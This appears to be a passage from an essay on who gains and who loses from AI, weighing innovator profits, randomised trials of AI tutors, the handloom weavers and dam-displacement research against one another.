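In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much innovators kept of the value they created in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits did not rise strongly with productivity, as they should have if innovators had kept most of that value, because most of the gain went into lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, that imitation then reduced their share by about 20 per cent a year, and that they kept about 2.2 per cent over the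 long run.

If an invention is worth 100 a year to society, its owner would earn 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 in the tenth, while society goes on receiving 100. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the owner's share is worth about 2.2 per cent of the total. This result depends heavily on how large the owner's share is at first and how quickly it shrinks. If an AI company could keep 30 per cent at first and its share shrank by only a twentieth each year, it would keep about 19 per cent of the total. So far rivals have copied new models quickly, which supports a low figure, but only a few companies can afford to build the best models.

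Many AI services are free, so their prices don't reflect their value. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services. The median for search engines was about $17,500 a year. That may be too high, since people may have been imagining a world in which everyone else could still search. But it suggests that ordinary users can gain far more than company revenues imply.

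This evidence doesn't show how the losers fare. Nordhaus divided the gain between innovators and everyone else, a group that includes both the clerk who lost a job and the customer who now pays a little less. A free chatbot doesn't replace the salary that paid the clerk's rent. His figures also come from decades in which most buyers earned wages, so lower prices helped people whose incomes were generally rising. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, lower prices would mainly benefit people who still had money to spend.

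Knowledge has a further advantage over water, because one farmer can use it without leaving less for the next. The best precedent may be the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. Public research institutes bred many of the varieties and let poor countries use them. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that a ten-year delay would have left developing countries 17 per cent poorer per person in 2010. No dam has had an effect on that scale. But *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) found that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than crop prices did. Farmers whose land didn't suit the new seeds got less for their harvest. A translator in a country that hardly uses AI could likewise end up being paid less.

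### When is full compensation cheap?

If AI makes the economy grow as fast as Dario Amodei thinks possible, compensating the people who lose out looks easy. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so growth of 10 per cent would add $3 trillion in the first year. Replacing the salaries of 10 million people who earn $60,000 each would cost $600 billion, a fifth of that.

This works only if AI produces much more than the work it replaces. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks 100 a year and AI can do exactly the same work for 20. The table compares the gain and the loss under different outcomes.

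| What happens | Gain to insurer and customers | Clerks' loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks find no other work | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| Clerks find work at 60 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| Clerks find no work, but AI also provides new services worth 200 | 280 | 100 | +180 |

In the first row, even the whole gain wouldn't fully compensate the clerks. The country produces the same output as before and spends 20 on computing to do so, though the clerks do have more free time. So the claim that compensation will be cheap depends on the forecast of explosive growth or on the clerks finding decent new work. Even if compensation is cheap, someone has to be willing to pay it, and in Telangana farmers got very little for land beneath some of the most expensive buildings in the world.

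### Four trials of AI tutors

One of the most common promises about AI is a good tutor for every child, and in 2026 researchers could test it. Four randomised trials report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Students | Effect on results |
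|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in junior secondary maths classes | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | 7,200, mostly in applied science and maths | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers used the company's Gemini model in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two students to each device. The average gain was large for so short a time, although the plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the devices and the work in pairs could explain part of the gain.

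Students who were already good at maths gained most. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started above average. On that trend, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. If the trend holds at the extremes, roughly the weakest tenth would have gained nothing or lost a little. Google admits that new classroom tools often widen gaps, and says it wants to narrow them.

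The Tennessee pupils were all behind in maths, so in that case the AI did reach children who needed help. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers, during the pupils' daily remedial sessions. It came with practice exercises from Khan Academy, an education charity, and the gains were about what earlier studies would predict from the exercises alone. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but in the second year the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. The whole programme costs about $15 a pupil each year, against several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, so a small gain can still be good value. The charity's founder, Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, instead emphasises the estimated effect of a full year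 of active participation, 0.14, which is a legitimate estimate but doesn't show that the AI contributed anything.

The University of Maryland's AI tutor did harm in a trial where half of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added it to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that students in those courses took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Their final grades also fell by 0.29 across all the courses, though that could more easily be chance. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university as for the others. Grades often count coursework, so some of the fall may reflect missing assignments rather than less knowledge. The tutor also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones.

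In Maryland, unlike with a dam, the people who lost out were the ones receiving the service, which was free. This is a problem for anyone who measures the gains from AI by how many people use it.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Instructors designed the AI for their own classes, building practice tutors, coaching agents and simulated clients to interview, and scores rose on exams that students took without AI. The researchers credit the freedom they gave instructors, and it would be encouraging if the people closest to a problem made better choices than a central office. But Maryland's instructors also chose the tutor's course materials and how it taught, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. The two trials also had different subjects and measured different things. With so few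 trials, the difference in design is only a plausible explanation for the opposite results.

The more secure lesson is that AI, unlike a reservoir, can sometimes be tried on a few people and withdrawn if it does harm. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before giving the tutor to all 40,000 students. Where such trials are possible, some of the harm that dams did is avoidable, but an employer that tests AI in a few departments will probably measure its own costs and not what happens to the staff who leave.

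### The handloom weavers

Economists more often compare AI with the Industrial Revolution than with dams. Acemoglu and Johnson use the British cotton industry as their example, which went through two rounds of automation with very different results.

In the first, machines took over spinning. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Weaving was still done by hand, so cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers. Their wages rose, and many former spinners took up the trade. Optimists about AI have this pattern in mind. The economist David Ricardo, who saw it happen, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

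Then the power loom automated weaving too. The average handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. Over roughly the same years, the amount of food a weaver's pay could buy fell by more than half. Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were asking Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts. In 1821 Ricardo changed his mind in print and concluded that if machinery could do all the work that people did, nobody would need workers.

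The power loom probably explains only part of the fall. Piece rates for weaving dropped after 1800, when there were hardly any power looms, and in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 of them against 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so people kept entering the trade even as pay fell. AI could similarly lower pay in jobs it doesn't automate, if office workers who lose their jobs all turn to driving or care work. Existing drivers and care workers would then be in the position of villages that have to take in people displaced by a dam.

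Wages across the British economy barely rose until the 1820s or 1830s, although economic historians who use a different price index find a somewhat better record. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later improvement to railways and other industries that created new kinds of work, and to wider voting rights and legal trade unions. Their *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI* argues that the outcome depends on how people use machines and on who decides. Many weavers also had nowhere to go, because enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, had made it harder to return to farming. An older form of development-induced displacement therefore probably made this one worse.

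Unlike people displaced by dams, the weavers were harmed by falling wages rather than an order to move. Those who went into the factories also lost control of their hours. People who expect AI to create new work can point to the spinners, who could move into weaving when machines took over spinning. But they had that option because weaving stayed a hand trade for decades before it was mechanised too. If AI can do the neighbouring tasks within a few years, displaced workers may have no equivalent trade to move into.

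However, the weavers' history doesn't show whether compensation works, because Parliament never seriously tried it. It rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808 and made poor relief harsher in 1834, when about 250,000 handloom weavers were still working. Dams provide much better evidence. Governments promised land, money and jobs to displaced people in dozens of countries, and researchers went back to see what those people had received. Dams also provide hundreds of cases, compared with one from the early cotton industry.

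### Which projects get studied

The cases may not be typical, though. Researchers, campaigners and journalists go to dams that provoke riots, and may never write about one that resettles 300 families without trouble. Scudder found that living standards had fallen at 36 of the 44 dams he could judge, or 82 per cent. If researchers are three times as likely to study a failure as a success, the true rate would be 60 per cent. For it to be as low as half, they would have to be four and a half times as likely, which is a strong assumption but not an absurd one.

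The records are also biased in the other direction. Lenders such as the World Bank leave more records than a government that builds with its own money, and many early dams displaced people whom nobody paid, counted or visited afterwards. Those families probably did worse than the families on record. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Duflo and Pande were partly responding to this problem. They were struck that people were arguing about dams without evidence on the average dam, so they used official records of India's large dams, including those that drew no protest. The poverty they found in the districts where the dams stood can't be an effect of studying only notorious projects, though district averages reveal little about the displaced families.

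Choosing dams as the comparison also introduces selection bias. Research on displacement covers only projects that displaced people, so it is bound to find losers. A comparison with vaccines or refrigerators would turn up far fewer. Acemoglu and Johnson likewise chose the trade that the power loom hit hardest. These histories are therefore better evidence of how people lose from progress, and of why help fails to reach them, than of how often either happens.

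Research on AI may lean the other way, because companies run many of the studies and have little reason to publicise a failure. Google registered its Sierra Leone trial before it began and plans to report on similar trials in other countries. Outsiders should therefore at least be able to notice if a result never appears.
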